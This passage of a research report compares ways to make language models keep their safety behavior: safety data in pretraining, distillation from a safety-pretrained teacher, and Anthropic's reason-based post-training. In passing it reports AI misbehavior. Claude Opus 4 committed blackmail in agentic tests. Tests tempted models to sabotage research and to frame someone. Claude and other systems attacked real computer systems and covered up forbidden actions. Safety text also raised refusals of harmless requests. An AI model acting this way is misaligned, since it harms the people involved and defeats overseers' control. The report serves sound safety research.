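The two copies of OLMo 2 performed almost identically on every test after SFT and learned the arithmetic equally well, but one kept much more of its refusal behavior. This is better evidence than most that a model's history matters beyond the behavior's starting rate, because the researchers repeated the post-training and controlled the earlier data. However, the behavior that resisted change was desirable and had come from SFT.

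The protection depended on the kind of text. Discussions of how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, but did not protect refusals consistently. Educational text protected them on some tests, while mathematics and the second kind of web text did not help. DPO changed the parameters of the two main copies by the same amount, so the safety text had not simply made the model harder to train.

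The order of the training text mattered even more. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of 21 points in the copy that saw the safety text last and by 36 points in the copy that saw it first, about as much as if the model had never trained on safety text. This fits the finding that memorized passages fade when the model doesn't see them again later in pretraining.

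The same 500 million tokens of safety text had less effect on models that had already had more pretraining. The protection fell from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens of pretraining to 3.0 at 504 billion, where it was smaller than the variation between seeds, and to 0.5 at 4 trillion. Lu and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the safety text equaled 1 percent of earlier training at the first point but only about 0.01 percent at the last. A window of 5 million tokens at the first point, also about 0.01 percent, had almost no effect either, which supports their explanation. If the share determines the effect, Olmo 3 would need about 59 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1 percent, more than half of its midtraining.

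But there was also less loss to prevent. After DPO, the model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens still refused about 85 percent of harmful requests even when its last tokens were web text, so its refusal rate can't have fallen by more than about 15 points. A lab that trains for this long may need the protection less.

The safety text reduced average capability by 0.9 points and made the OLMo 2 model refuse more harmless requests. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the models' replies were. The surviving behavior was therefore partly a general habit of refusing, which is less useful than sound judgment about which requests are harmful.

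### Passing robustness to another model

Someone who can't afford safety pretraining may be able to get its benefits by training an ordinary model to imitate a safety-pretrained one. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used the safety-pretrained model of Maini and colleagues as a teacher for ordinary models. In their method, on-policy distillation, the student writes a reply to a prompt. At each token, the teacher calculates its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student also trains on normal conversations to preserve its abilities.

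The main student model was SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the same number as the teacher. The table shows attack success before and after fine-tuning on school mathematics, and average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Before | After | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Student, ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
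| Student, taught on its own replies | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Student, taught on the teacher's replies | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student, with a teacher that had only ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

Distillation reduced the rebound by more than half without reducing accuracy, but only when the student trained on its own replies and the teacher had been through safety pretraining. Shang and colleagues explain the first condition by saying that such a student is corrected on mistakes it actually makes. *RL's Razor* also found that training on a model's own output disturbed its existing abilities less.

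The result weakens the case for doing all alignment work in pretraining. The student had ordinary pretraining, yet later training gave it much of the teacher's robustness, so late safety training doesn't have to be shallow. The teacher's pretraining was still necessary, but it only had to be done once.

The teacher's low accuracy is probably due mostly to its shorter training rather than to safety training. It trained on about 600 billion tokens, while Hugging Face trained SmolLM2 on about 11 trillion. In Sam's experiment, the model that never trained on safety documents was just as weak in mathematics, scoring 4.9 percent on GSM8K against the teacher's 5.3 percent. The difference in training length also confounds comparisons of robustness between the teacher and SmolLM2.

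The method also worked on larger models from another family, but the benefit was smaller. After fine-tuning on mathematics, a distilled Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an attack success rate of 11.6 percent, compared with 18.7 percent for one with ordinary safety training. With 8 billion parameters, the rates were 11.9 and 16.7 percent. Distillation also helped a model that handles images. Its attack success rate rose to 9 percent after fine-tuning on science questions, compared with 33 percent without distillation.

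Deliberate attacks were harder to resist. When 10 percent of the mathematics examples were replaced with harmful ones, the distilled SmolLM2 complied with 51 percent of a different set of harmful requests, and the ordinary one with 57 percent. At 20 percent, the two did not differ, while the teacher's rate was only 23 percent.

### What better post-training can do

Anthropic's experience with Claude supports putting effort into post-training, because bad behavior learned in pretraining appeared only in situations that post-training had not covered well. *Teaching Claude Why* traces the blackmail by Claude Opus 4 partly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. When tested as an agent with tools, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4, misbehavior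 was considerably more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Anthropic then compared ways to close the gap. In three tests, it tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misbehavior after different kinds of fine-tuning.

| Training conversations | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
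| Similar temptations, which the AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with the AI's ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action helped surprisingly little. Training on explanations of the reasons for it helped much more. Training on 3 million tokens of advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations close to the tests, and it did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Leaving out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution more closely, raised the rate of misaligned behavior from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

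Anthropic could find this out only by trying many datasets. The researchers ran most of their experiments with SFT because it was quick to repeat, and they say the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. Much of this work can now run without people. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working by itself, trained other models and improved their scores on benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure without reducing their capabilities. This kind of search would be impractical if every attempt needed a new pretraining run.

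Better benchmark scores may not mean better behavior elsewhere. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. It also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. That was months after Anthropic adopted the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, so they clearly did not solve the whole problem. *Teaching Claude Why* warns that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

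The two lines of research also use different tests, and a method could pass one and fail the other. Anthropic checked that the benefits of its constitution documents and improved conversations lasted through its own reinforcement learning. Maini's and Shang's teams checked what happens when someone else fine-tunes the finished model.

### Comparing the costs

Each of Sam's pretraining runs took 32 H100 chips six to seven days, or about 5,000 chip-hours. Fine-tuning took 4 chips about 4 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a pretraining run costs about $10,000 and a round of fine-tuning about $32, so one pretraining run costs as much as roughly 300 rounds of fine-tuning.

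Preparing the data also takes computation. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and training on one takes about six. Rewriting 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take about a quarter as much computation as pretraining Maini's model. If the same share of Olmo 3 7B's data needed rewriting, the work would take about 6 percent as much computation as pretraining that model. The expense would be minor for a larger developer, and Maini's team has published its datasets, so others can reuse them.

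| Where the effort goes | Amount of safety text | Measured cost to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | More than 100 billion tokens | No clear loss of capability |
| Last window of pretraining | 500 million tokens | 0.9 points of capability, more refusals of harmless requests |
| Distillation from a safer model | Prompts from the published safety datasets | No loss on average for SmolLM2 |

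Adding specialized data during pretraining can save money overall if the model gets enough use, though companies usually assume that fine-tuning a finished model is the cheapest option. Datology AI mixed about 300 million tokens on a subject into the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, repeating them up to 33 times, then fine-tuned the model on the same data. The final loss was only 0.8 to 2 percent lower than with fine-tuning alone, but fine-tuning alone needed up to 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss. On mathematical proofs, the model beat a 3-billion-parameter model that had trained on the subject only in fine-tuning. The smaller model costs less to run, and the saving covered the extra cost of pretraining after about 1 trillion tokens of use.

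The same could be true of safety if early work made enough later repairs unnecessary, but Datology AI measured only subject knowledge. It also found that smaller datasets were better added later in pretraining, because too much repetition leads to overfitting. Good safety data is often scarce, which is another reason not to spread a small amount of it over the whole run.

### Choices for different developers

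A laboratory that keeps its models on its own servers controls most of their later training, so if a new problem appears, it can correct the model and replace the old version. Most of its alignment effort should therefore go into post-training, where it can try many datasets and cover situations that nobody foresaw during pretraining. Training on conversations that explain the reasons for good behavior looks like the best use of that effort.

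The laboratory should still put some safety material into the end of pretraining. In Tice's experiment, documents about well-behaved AIs worked almost as well when added after midtraining as when spread throughout, and adding them late took a small fraction of the text. Li and colleagues tested documents about a model's spec, which also take little compute to use because they can be added to an existing base model. Feng and colleagues' results also support dividing data between pretraining and post-training. The laboratory should measure the benefit after its own reinforcement learning, because OpenAI found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear after training for reasoning.

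Robustness matters more for open-weight developers because they can't recall a released model, and pretraining is the best opportunity to provide it. *Deep Ignorance* supports filtering out specific dangerous knowledge, but for toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests, rewriting and refusals look better than filtering. Rewriting deliberately preserves information, so it would be the wrong treatment for instructions on making a weapon. Because users can switch off SafeBeam, the relevant results for open-weight developers are Sam's under ordinary decoding, which favor introducing safety documents after about 20 percent of pretraining and keeping them until the end.

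People who can only fine-tune have to choose their starting model carefully. Benchmark scores are not enough, as Lu's nearly identical copies showed, and few developers publish what a model trained on last. A direct test is to fine-tune each candidate briefly on the same harmless data and count how many refusals it loses, which costs tens of dollars for small models.

If the best candidate model loses too much of its safe behavior in fine-tuning, distillation from a safety-pretrained model can recover part of it. Shang's team did this with a public teacher and public prompts, but only one such teacher has been tested so far. Whichever model developers choose, the final safety test has to come after the last round of fine-tuning.
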